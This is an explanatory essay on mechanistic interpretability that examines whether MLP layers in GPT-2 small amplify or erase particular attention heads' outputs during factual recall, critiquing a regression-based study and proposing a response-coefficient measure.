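# Whether MLP layers in transformers gate the outputs of attention heads

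## What a transformer layer adds together, and why selection is a question

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that might come next. It has a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is attention, which consists of several attention heads that move information from one token position to another. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately.

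The attention heads in a transformer layer run in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied how models complete prompts such as "The capital of France is". They found that only a few heads directly helped the right answer, even though all the heads' outputs were added with equal weight. This raised the question of how the model selects what the useful heads contributed. They proposed that the MLP that follows amplifies the outputs of some heads and erases those of others.

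### The layer as a sum

Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every head and MLP adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing and keeps what each component adds unless a later component removes it. A component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a learned matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector.

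An attention head first multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix, which gives one value vector per token. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights, called the head's attention pattern, sum to one and depend on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from each position the head can attend to. Finally, the head multiplies the average by its output matrix, which gives a vector with the same dimension as the stream. If a head at the end of "The capital of France is" puts most of its attention on "France", then most of what it writes there comes from the "France" position.

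With H heads in a layer, and a_h for the vector that head h writes, the layer computes:

r_mid = r_pre + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_H

r_post = r_mid + m, where m = MLP(r_mid)

Here r_pre is the stream entering the layer, r_mid is the stream after attention, and r_post is the stream that the next layer receives. Each is a vector at a single token position. The MLP takes r_mid as input, so its input already includes the outputs of the attention heads in the same layer.

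The MLP contains hidden units, or neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has an input direction and an output direction. It takes the dot product of its input direction with the stream, applies an activation function, and multiplies its output direction by the result. GPT-2's activation function is the GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. The MLP's output m is the sum of all the neurons' scaled output directions, plus a constant vector.

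One complication is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a head or an MLP reads it. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor varies with the input, but it is the same for every entry in the vector, so it scales every head's contribution by the same factor and can't strengthen one head relative to another.

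### What "equal weight" means

Textbook descriptions of attention hide the sum. They stack the heads' averaged value vectors, z_1 to z_H, into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix W_O. To see that this is plain addition, cut W_O into blocks of columns, one block per head:

W_O · [z_1; z_2; …; z_H] = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_H z_H

Each term on the right is one head's output, a_h = W_h z_h. The stacked version exists because one big matrix product runs faster on the hardware. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, admits to having thought of the output matrix as "recombining" the heads, a word that suggests something more elaborate than adding them up. (GPT-2 also adds a constant bias vector at this point, the same for every input.)

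Equal weight means that each a_h enters the sum with a coefficient of 1. A fixed coefficient per head would make no difference, because training could absorb it into W_h. The standard layer has no input-dependent coefficient that scales a head's output after the head has computed it.

The heads do not necessarily contribute equally. One head's output matrix may have much larger entries than another's, and value vectors vary in length from token to token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some heads write almost nothing because they spread their attention over tokens with near-zero value vectors. A good deal of selection can therefore happen before the head outputs are added. Lv and colleagues looked for signs of it by measuring the lengths of the head outputs and running a principal component analysis for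 outliers. They found nothing meaningful, so they turned to the MLP.

A made-up example shows what information is lost when the head outputs are added. The stream has three dimensions, the first of which stands for "France", and the layer has four heads. The table gives the head outputs on two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Head 2 | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
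| Head 3 | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Head 4 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Total | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

On prompt A, head 1 writes "France" strongly and two other heads partly cancel it. On prompt B, head 1 writes nothing and head 2 writes "France" weakly. The head outputs have the same sum on both prompts, so if r_pre is also the same, r_mid is too, and the MLP must give the same output because r_mid is its only input. A neuron whose input direction is the first coordinate gets 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 on prompt A and 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 on prompt B, and the activation function acts once, on that total. An MLP can therefore respond to a direction in the stream, but not to which head wrote it.

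That would hardly matter if every head had its own directions, because a direction would then identify its head. But GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, doesn't have room for this. It has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and its stream has 768 dimensions. Each head works with 64-dimensional vectors, so its output always stays within a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. The heads of one layer would just fit without overlap (12 × 64 = 768), but they would leave no room for the embedding, the MLPs or the other layers. All 144 heads together would need 9,216 dimensions, twelve times as many as the stream has, so they have to share.

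The MLPs add to the crowding. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Still, sharing the stream causes less interference than my three-coordinate example might suggest, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues also stress that individual heads can easily write to separate subspaces and avoid interacting.

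Later components can still select from the sum, because each reads the residual stream through its own matrix, which picks up some directions and ignores others. Addition itself can also help produce the correct answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall in which separate contributions, some tied to the subject of the prompt and some to the relation it asks about, add up to favor that answer. So even though the heads' outputs are summed with equal weight, selection could happen in several ways, and an MLP that scales particular heads up and down is only one possibility.

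### Measuring what a head contributes

Tests of that candidate rely on a few standard methods, the simplest of which is to read token scores from the stream. At the top of the model, a final normalisation and an "unembedding" matrix turn the last state of the stream into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit first or compare two tokens. They can also apply the same steps to earlier states of the stream, a method called the logit lens. Lv and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small, counting layers from zero, and found that the country name became noticeable after layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. But the method can miss a component's effect. When they applied it to the layer-10 MLP's output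 alone, it gave both the country and the capital a probability of zero, even though adding that output to the stream put the capital ahead.

Applied to one head's output, this kind of reading gives the head's direct effect on the logits, which is how much its vector raises or lowers a token's score as part of the final stream. The final normalisation complicates this because its divisor depends on the whole stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the divisor at the value it had in the actual run, which makes the reading linear, so the contributions of separate components add. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses a similar attribution, head by head, to find heads that favour a memorised answer and heads that favour one given in the prompt. A direct effect leaves out everything that happens because later components read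 the head's output. If an MLP doubled what a head had written, the increase would appear in the MLP's direct effect, and the head's direct effect would not change.

Ablation also captures those later consequences. Researchers replace a component's output during a run, let the rest of the model carry on, and measure how the result changes, which gives the component's total effect. This effect depends heavily on the replacement chosen. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the obvious choice, zero, gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They used the average over a set of reference prompts instead. Another option, resample ablation, uses the output from a different prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both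 mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the reference prompts and keep what they have in common. Averaging a head's output over "The capital of X is" for many countries would remove the information about which country it is, but might well keep the information that a capital is wanted. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that affect the outcome and often go unstated.

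Ablation can also make a head look less important than it was. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though removal should also disturb whatever depends on that layer. The total was smaller because later layers changed their outputs and partly compensated. Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation, since removing a vector from the stream changes the divisor and rescales everything else. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where that effect is largest. A later MLP may therefore appear to react to a missing head when part of the change is only rescaling.

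Path patching narrows the intervention to one route through the model. Wang and colleagues introduced it with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both. Then they reran the original with one head's output swapped for its value on the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original values. They saved what a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the end of the stream, received in this run. Finally, they ran the original sentence again with that saved value at the receiver and measured how much the score of "Mary" over "John" changed. Swapping any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered it sharply, and swapping either of two others, in layers 10 and 11, raised it.

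In this procedure, Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct effect" of a head includes every MLP's response to that head. McGrath and colleagues use the same term for a measure that excludes those responses, so an MLP's amplification or erasure of a head's output would affect only the first measure. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths by giving each place that uses a component's output its own copy of that output. This makes it possible to change what a single MLP receives from a head without changing what the head sends directly to the logits.

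Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why it is worth separating a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through an MLP. The head may act only through the MLP, or it may act on the answer directly while the MLP reads the same signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching of the head's output gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because the head has a direct effect only in the second. In that case, the two routes should push the answer in the same direction if the MLP boosts the signal, and in opposite directions if it cancels it. A push in the same direction doesn't prove that the MLP amplifies the signal, though, because an MLP that read "France" and wrote "Paris" would also produce one.

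## Stating the gating hypothesis so that it can be tested

In Lv and colleagues' account of factual recall, a few heads carry "France" to the last position of the prompt. The MLP in the same layer then acts as what they call an "activation" for the heads, writing vectors that point along some heads' outputs, amplifying them, and against others, erasing them. This makes "France" stand out in the residual stream, and a deeper MLP later shifts the stream from "France" towards "Paris". Lv and colleagues supported the claim about amplifying and erasing with a regression that fits the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs.

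Under this wording, an MLP that shrinks a head's output by 5% and one that removes it completely could both count as erasing it. It is also unclear whether the MLP has to treat the same head differently on different prompts, or treat it differently from everything else in the stream.

### Where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues suggested something similar in 2021. Because the residual stream is crowded, some neurons and attention heads might free up room by deleting old information, which they would do by reading a vector and writing its negative. The weights gave hints of this "memory management". Some neurons had output directions nearly opposite to their input directions, and some heads attended mostly to the current token and had matrices that reversed part of what they read. Elhage and colleagues added that these components might delete information only in some cases, and this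 conditional version is the closest to gating.

Memory management differs from gating, though. Its purpose is to free space, so a component can clear a vector long after other layers have used it, whichever component wrote it. Gating means choosing between heads, and it includes amplification, which frees no space. Evidence that MLPs delete vectors therefore supports only part of the gating hypothesis.

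The clearest early example of deletion fits memory management better than gating. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a small four-layer model. One head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed almost intact in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together removed about 91% of it. Heads rather than MLPs did the erasing, and they acted two layers after the vector was written. McGrath and colleagues did find that late MLPs in their model worked against earlier output by lowering the score of the most likely token, but this finding is about a token rather than any particular head. Lv and colleagues cite all three works as precedents and describe their own advance as quantifying what the MLP does to individual heads.

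### A coefficient for the MLP's response

Janiak and colleagues measured erasure with a projection ratio, (a · b) / ‖b‖², which gives the proportion of a vector b that is present in a vector a. If b is one component's output and a is another's, a ratio of −1 means the second component writes the exact opposite of the first along b.

Two components can write opposite vectors without either one reacting to the other. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* uses "erasure" only for cases with a causal link, and excludes cases where a third component upstream causes both writes. Janiak and colleagues checked for the link by zeroing the first head's output in the erasing heads' value input. With this change, 91% of the first head's output remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run. Most of the erasure therefore depended on reading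 that output.

The response coefficient builds this check into the measure. It is this reference's own yardstick, not one from the literature:

c_h = ( [m(r) − m(r − a_h)] · a_h ) / ‖a_h‖²

Here r is the stream after attention (r_mid in the earlier notation), a_h is the output of head h, and m(r) is the MLP's output when its input is r. We compute c_h by running the model once to save r and a_h, then running only the MLP again with a_h subtracted from its input. Nothing else in the input has changed, so the difference in square brackets is the MLP's response to a_h. The dot product keeps the part of the response that lies along a_h, and dividing by the squared length of a_h expresses that part as a fraction of a_h.

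If c_h = −1, the MLP writes the exact opposite of the head's output along a_h, erasing it completely. If c_h = 0, the MLP adds nothing along a_h, although a_h may still cause it to write something in other directions. If c_h is above 0, the MLP amplifies the head's output. For example, at c_h = 0.5 it adds half of that output again.

The net gain, 1 + c_h, is how much of the head's output remains at the end of the layer. The head and the MLP together add a_h + m(r) to the stream. Without the head's output, the MLP would add m(r − a_h). The difference is a_h + [m(r) − m(r − a_h)], and its component along a_h is (1 + c_h)a_h. A gain of 0 means that the MLP has cancelled the head's output along a_h, and a negative gain means that it has reversed it.

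*Explorations of Self-Repair* gives an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later component, which depends on the first, adds −0.7x, leaving 0.3x. In vector terms, c_h would be −0.7 and the net gain would be 0.3. If a third component had instead caused both writes, the −0.7 would appear in both m(r) and m(r − a_h) and cancel in the subtraction. The projection ratio would still be −0.7, but c_h would be 0.

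It also helps to write the coefficient as a product:

c_h = (length of the response / length of a_h) × (cosine of the angle between them)

In a stream with 768 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.04 (1/√768). A response five times as long as a_h, in an unrelated direction, would therefore give a coefficient of around ±0.18 by chance. Experiments should report the cosine alongside c_h, because a modest coefficient could come from a small response along a_h or from a large response to something else.

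Subtracting a_h also changes the divisor in the layer normalisation before the MLP. *Explorations of Self-Repair* found that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, zeroing a head's output always reduced the divisor in the final normalisation on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor before an MLP could shrink in the same way, and c_h would then include responses to vectors the head didn't write. Holding the divisor at its original value avoids this.

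Subtracting all of a_h may also give the MLP an input unlike any it received in training. A smaller change is to replace a_h throughout the formula with the difference between a_h and the head's average output. This version measures how the MLP responds to the part of the head's output that is specific to this prompt.

### One neuron and two heads

A single neuron is enough to show what conditional erasure looks like, and also why it may fall short of gating a head. Suppose a head writes x along a direction d of length 1, which stands for "France". A neuron in the MLP subtracts

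ReLU(x + 4s − 4)

along d. ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The number s is 1 if some feature of the context is present and 0 if it isn't. For instance, the feature might be that the sentence has moved on from geography. The neuron reads d and the context feature together, adds a constant of −4, and writes against d.

Let x = 2. Without the feature, the neuron computes ReLU(2 − 4) = 0, so the head's output is unchanged. With the feature, it computes ReLU(2 + 4 − 4) = 2 and subtracts 2, which cancels the head's output. If we remove the head from the neuron's input, the neuron writes 0 in both cases, so c_h is 0 without the feature and −1 with it. This looks like gating, since the same head output is kept in one context and cancelled in another.

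Now let a second head write 1 along d:

| Context feature | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Neuron subtracts | Left along d | c for head 1 | c for head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| Present | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | undefined |
| Absent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Present | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When the context feature is present, the neuron erases both heads' outputs, because it responds to a direction, whichever head wrote it. If the second head had written along a direction perpendicular to both d and the context feature, the neuron would have erased only the first head's output. So whether this neuron gates a head or only a direction depends on what the other heads write.

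A head's coefficient can also change because of another head. If a second head writes −1 along d and the feature is present, the two heads' outputs sum to 1 along d, and the neuron removes all of it. Without head 1, the neuron's input would be −1 and it would write nothing. Its response to head 1 is therefore −1 along d, half the size of what head 1 wrote, so head 1's coefficient is now −0.5 even though nothing is left along d. Coefficients measured one head at a time need not add up to the MLP's effect on the heads' summed output.

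Many recent models use gated MLPs, whose neurons could do this more directly. Each neuron reads two values from the stream, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the two. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a "conditional depletion" neuron that uses one value for the condition and the other for the direction it writes against. In the paper's example, the neuron removes "review" as a guess for the next word when the stream indicates that a verb should come next. Such a neuron can scale a direction smoothly, without the threshold in my example. But "gated" describes how the neuron is built, and this neuron too would treat "review" the same way whichever head had written it.

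### What would count as gating a head

If an MLP gates a head, the MLP's response should lie along the direction of the head's output, change with the input, be specific to that head when compared with a baseline, and affect the model's behaviour. Each condition rules out something that could be mistaken for gating.

To count as gating, the MLP's response has to lie along the head's output, because an MLP can depend on a head completely without gating it. If the MLP reads "France" from the head's output and writes "Paris" in a perpendicular direction, c_h is 0, even though removing the head would remove "Paris". This is transformation, in which the MLP uses the head's output to write something new. Lv and colleagues treat the step from country to capital as separate from amplification, so on their account an MLP can do either.

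Gerstner and Schütze point out that a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" may look like one that strengthens what it reads, because related concepts can have similar directions. Suppose a head writes a "France" vector, and the MLP responds by writing a "Paris" vector of the same length that has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Then c_h = 0.3, which looks like amplification, but only 9% of the response's squared length lies along the head's output. The cosine and the part of the response outside that direction show that most of the response is new.

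This problem is worse for head 8 in layer 9, the head that matters most for capitals in GPT-2 small. Lv and colleagues found that it moves country names to the last position and that its weights also map countries to their capitals, so its output can already contain some "Paris". An MLP that added more "Paris" would then be amplifying part of the head's output, even though it could have worked out "Paris" from "France" by itself. A positive c_h doesn't show whether the MLP is responding to "Paris" or to "France". Splitting a_h into a country part and a capital part, and removing each separately from the MLP's input, would at least show which one the MLP is responding to.

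MLPs also write useful outputs that don't depend on the head in question. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that MLPs at the last position boost many answers of the right kind, such as many capitals, without favouring the correct one. The pattern is much the same whichever subject the prompt names, so for a head that carries only the subject, these outputs would probably cancel out of c_h.

Gating, unlike fixed scaling, changes with the input. If the MLP removed 30% of a head's output on every prompt, multiplying the head's output matrix by 0.7 could achieve the same reduction, although the MLP's other neurons would then also receive the reduced output. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling*, use the same algebra when they remove some heads from a layer and scale up the sum of the rest to compensate.

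Some models have explicit fixed coefficients of this kind. *NormFormer* (2021) gives each head a learned number that multiplies its output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses similar multipliers to find heads that a translation model can do without. It calls the multipliers "gates" but notes that, unlike usual gates, they don't depend on the input sentence. Such multipliers can switch a head off permanently, but they can't pass "France" on one prompt and block it on the next.

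An MLP's effect can vary between prompts simply because the head's output varies. According to Lv and colleagues, head 8 in layer 9 is active mainly on prompts about countries. An MLP that doubled the head's output on every prompt would have a large effect on country prompts and almost none elsewhere, but attention would have done all the selecting. Evidence of gating therefore requires a change in c_h, preferably between prompts where the head writes about equally strongly. Without the context feature, my example neuron leaves a head output of 2 unchanged but subtracts 2 from an output of 6, so c_h goes from 0 to −1/3 only because the head wrote more. The neuron is limiting how much is written in that direction, which is weaker than selecting by context.

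A baseline is needed because an MLP might partly cancel everything in the stream, which is called damping. In the regression by Lv and colleagues, all twelve heads in layer 1 of GPT-2 small have negative coefficients, and so does the stream that enters the layer. A coefficient of −0.4 for one head means little if the others have about the same. One baseline is the other heads in the layer on the same prompt. Another is the MLP's response to an artificial vector of the same length as a_h, added to its input. If the MLP removes 40% of the artificial vector as well, it hasn't singled out the head. Since an MLP has no information about which head wrote what, "singling out" a head can reasonably be taken to mean treating the directions it is using differently from the directions the others are using. I think this is the most that the hypothesis can claim, and it would be enough to solve the selection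 problem whenever the useful head is mostly alone in using its direction.

The last condition is about behaviour, because even near-complete erasure of a head's output may have little to do with how the model chooses an answer. Janiak and colleagues gave their model the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Judged by its direct effect on the logits, the head whose output the later heads erase seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But this effect was just as strong when they fed the head unrelated text, so it didn't depend on the prompt. Here the later heads were cancelling a side effect of a vector that other components may have needed earlier.

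To test whether an MLP's response affects behaviour, one could subtract c_h · a_h from the stream just after the MLP and run the remaining layers as usual. This undoes the amplification or erasure and leaves the rest of the MLP's output in place. If the MLP was amplifying a head that carries "France", the score of "Paris" should fall relative to other capitals. If it was erasing a head that carries something misleading, the score of "Paris" should also fall. A small change would be harder to interpret, since later layers can compensate for what the intervention removed.

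## Fitting the MLP's output to the heads' outputs

Lv and colleagues recorded the outputs of the heads and the MLP on 225 prompts, then fitted a weighted sum of the head outputs to the MLP's output. They read a positive weight as amplification and a negative weight as erasure. They did not remove heads from the MLP's input to see how it responded.

### Finding the heads that carry the country

The main experiments use GPT-2 small and 15 countries with their capitals. Lv and colleagues put each country into 15 templates, such as "Don't forget, the capital of X is" and "Without a doubt, the capital of X is", which differ only in their opening words. They analyze the last position, where the model has to predict the capital.

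To find the heads that help the model answer correctly, they patched the path from each head to the end of the residual stream, replacing the head's output at the last position with its average over all 225 prompts. They then measured the percentage change in the correct capital's logit, after subtracting the average logit. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) had the largest positive effects.

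Both heads attend mostly to the country. To check that they also copy its name, Lv and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output at the last position with the country's unembedding vector, which the model uses to score the country's token. A larger dot product means that the head writes the name more strongly. Across prompts, the dot product correlated with the head's attention to the country at 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0.

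Unlike L9H8, L10H0 has no mapping from countries to capitals in its weights, and it is active on other tasks too. Lv and colleagues describe it as something like an amplifier for L9H8, or for whichever answer is already strongest in the residual stream. If they are right, this later attention head does some of the amplifying that might otherwise be attributed to the MLP.

Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, work against the right answer. When Lv and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages, the probability of the country's name recovered somewhat in layer 10, but the capital's rose only slightly. These heads seem to mainly suppress the country's name. They are useful for comparison because an MLP that selects helpful head outputs should presumably treat theirs differently from those of L9H8 and L10H0.

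### The regression

Having found nothing useful in the lengths and principal components of the head outputs, Lv and colleagues asked whether the MLP's output could be written as a combination of the other terms in the layer's sum:

m ≈ b + w_0 a_0 + w_1 a_1 + … + w_11 a_11 + w_r r_pre

Here m is the MLP's output, a_0 to a_11 are the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, and r_pre is the stream entering the layer. Each regression coefficient w is a single number shared by all 225 prompts and all 768 vector entries. The intercept b is a vector of 768 numbers, also shared by all prompts. Each layer has its own fit, with 13 coefficients and 768 intercept entries to match 172,800 recorded numbers (225 × 768).

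Putting the fitted output into the layer's sum shows what the coefficients mean:

r_post ≈ b + (1 + w_0) a_0 + … + (1 + w_11) a_11 + (1 + w_r) r_pre

According to the fit, the net gain of head h is 1 + w_h. This has the same form as the net gain 1 + c_h, but the response coefficient c_h comes from comparing two runs of the MLP on one prompt, with and without the head's output. The regression coefficient w_h summarises how the vectors vary together over many prompts, and computing it requires no intervention.

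The intercept absorbs whatever stays constant. At the best fit, b equals the average MLP output minus the same weighted sum of the average head outputs and the average incoming stream. Substituting this into the regression gives, with bars for averages over the prompts:

m − m̄ ≈ w_0 (a_0 − ā_0) + … + w_11 (a_11 − ā_11) + w_r (r_pre − r̄_pre)

The coefficients therefore depend only on how the vectors change from prompt to prompt, which in this dataset means with the country and the opening words. Lv and colleagues expected the intercept to contain more complicated transformations of the head outputs, along with knowledge that the MLP adds. Because the intercept is constant, it can contain only the part of these that is the same across the prompts.

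Lv and colleagues solved the regression by gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the mean squared error. They used 60,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.005 and a momentum of 0.99. For cross-validation, they divided the prompts into four parts and fitted the regression four times, each time measuring the error on a different part after fitting on the other three. The starting values made little difference, as expected for a linear regression, which has no false minima. The four fits mostly agreed, although Lv and colleagues acknowledge that a few coefficients diverged.

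To check that the fit was faithful to the model, they replaced the MLP's output in each layer with its fitted value. The average KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones was 0.21, where zero means the predictions are identical. If the divergence is in nats (based on natural logarithms), the modified model assigned tokens drawn from the original predictions about 81% of their original probability, as a geometric mean (e^−0.21). The average logit of the correct capital was 13.08 in the original model and 13.15 in the modified one.

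Lv and colleagues call this a close match. I think it shows that the fitted vectors can replace the real ones on these prompts, though they don't report how well the intercept alone would do. They give a percentage error for each layer, between 0.37% and 1.71%, but they appear to divide the error in a typical entry by the length of the whole vector, which makes the error look much smaller than it is.

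### Coefficients in layers 9 and 10

The layer 9 MLP matters most for the hypothesis because it comes directly after L9H8. The table gives its coefficients and those of the MLPs in the next two layers. The values for layers 9 and 11 come from fits to all the prompts, but those for layer 10 are my averages of the four cross-validation fits.

| Term | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
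| Head 0 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Head 1 | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Head 2 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Head 3 | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.31 |
| Head 4 | −0.26 | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 1.55 |
| Head 6 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
| Head 7 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Head 8 | 0.08 | −0.87 | 0.13 |
| Head 9 | −0.09 | −0.53 | 0.98 |
| Head 10 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Head 11 | −0.64 | −0.37 | 0.22 |
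| Incoming stream | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In layer 9, only three of the thirteen coefficients are positive. The largest is for L9H8, and the other two are for head 2 and the incoming stream. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP enhances L9H8's output, making the country's name and some capitals stand out in the stream.

L9H8 ends the layer at 1.08 times its original strength (its net gain, calculated from the table). The median net gain of the other eleven heads is 0.91, so the MLP strengthens L9H8 by about 19% relative to a typical head in the layer. Head 11 is the exception, with a net gain of only 0.36, so L9H8 ends up three times as strong relative to it as before. Both results are fairly stable across the four cross-validation fits, with L9H8's coefficient between 0.07 and 0.08 and head 11's between −0.57 and −0.75.

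The MLP strengthens L9H8's output by only about 3% relative to everything that earlier layers had written, because the incoming stream itself has a net gain of 1.05. Most of L9H8's advantage over the other heads in its layer comes from the MLP weakening them. That could still count as selection among those heads, but a 3% change seems too small to explain why a country's name becomes prominent in the stream. The name may be prominent mostly because L9H8 has just written it.

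Having mostly negative coefficients isn't unusual either. In layers 1 and 2, all of them are negative. Layer 9 differs in that its most useful head has the highest coefficient, but a random ranking of twelve heads would put that head first one time in twelve. The largest positive coefficients are in other layers. For example, head 2 in layer 7 has a coefficient between 0.77 and 0.97, although it isn't one of the two heads that path patching ranked highest. Head 11 in the same layer has a coefficient between −1.42 and −1.59, which would mean that the MLP cancels the head's output and partly reverses it.

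Layer 10 offers a second test, because it contains L10H0, the other head that carries the country. Lv and colleagues report this layer's coefficients but discuss only its intercept. L10H0 has a coefficient of −0.07, so the MLP slightly weakens its output, for a net gain of 0.93. That is a little above the median of 0.88 for the other heads in the layer, but three of them have higher net gains. L10H7, which suppresses the country's name, has a net gain of 0.90, so according to the fit, the MLP scales the outputs of these two opposing heads almost equally.

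The model may no longer need the country's name in layer 10, because the capital overtakes it there. Strengthening L10H0 would then serve no purpose. If so, a head's usefulness to the final answer isn't enough to predict whether an MLP should amplify it.

### The intercept and the step from country to capital

Adding the layer-10 MLP's output to the residual stream raises the capital's logit above the country's, even though the logit lens finds neither token in that output. Lv and colleagues explain this with the angles between vectors. The MLP's output has a cosine of 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's, about what two unrelated vectors would have. The stream's cosine with the country's vector falls from 0.213 before the MLP to 0.160 after it, and its cosine with the capital's falls from 0.197 to 0.155. The country's cosine is still slightly higher, but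 the capital now has the higher logit because logits also depend on the vectors' lengths.

They proposed that the MLP turns the stream away from the country and towards the capital. To test this, they projected the MLP's output and the intercept onto the plane that contains the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital. The projected output had a cosine of 0.361 with the direction from country to capital, and the projected intercept had a cosine of 0.946. They took this as evidence that the intercept carries out the step from country to capital, and that the regression is a valid way to analyse an MLP.

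A cosine of 0.946 is less impressive in a plane than in the full 768-dimensional residual stream, where it would practically never occur by chance. In a plane, a random direction would reach it about 10% of the time, because it only has to fall within 19 degrees of the target on either side. A random direction would reach 0.361 about 38% of the time.

The two results also differ because of how the intercept is calculated. It is the average MLP output minus the fitted multiples of the heads' outputs and the incoming stream. In layer 10, the stream's coefficient is 0.10 and the incoming stream favours the country, so subtracting a tenth of it should leave a vector that points more clearly towards the capital.

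Since the intercept is the same for France and Japan, it can only push from the names of countries towards the names of capitals in general. This fits the finding in *Summing Up the Facts* that MLPs boost many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. The choice of Paris over Tokyo must come from something that varies with the prompt, such as the capitals that L9H8 writes or the part of the MLP's output that the intercept leaves out. The constant push isn't gating, because it doesn't depend on any head's output.

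### Amplifying the wrong heads in the last layer

In the last layer, the capital's probability falls. Lv and colleagues found the same drop in other models and call it an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism, which might protect a model from large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. Most heads in layer 11 of GPT-2 small attend mainly to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and some write frequent tokens such as "the" and "and". Lv and colleagues suggest that these outputs lower the capital's probability. When they forced the heads to attend only to the last position, the capital's probability after attention rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

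Eight of the twelve heads in this layer have positive coefficients, and the incoming stream has a coefficient of only 0.01. Head 5's coefficient is 1.55, which would mean its output leaves the layer at about two and a half times its original strength. Lv and colleagues infer that the MLP amplifies the suppression that the heads began.

The intercept also seems to play a part. It has a cosine of 0.933 with the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text, so it pushes the model towards common words. Subtracting it from the residual stream raised the capital's probability at the end of the layer from 15.51% to 25.93%. This intervention supports the paper's account of the intercept, but it doesn't test the coefficients. Testing those would require undoing the amplification of the heads while leaving the intercept in place.

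Lv and colleagues describe a decline both after the heads and after the MLP. But if the starting figures of 13.41% and 15.51% both come from the unmodified model on the same prompts, the capital's probability was slightly higher after the MLP than before it. That would be hard to reconcile with an MLP that adds to the suppression.

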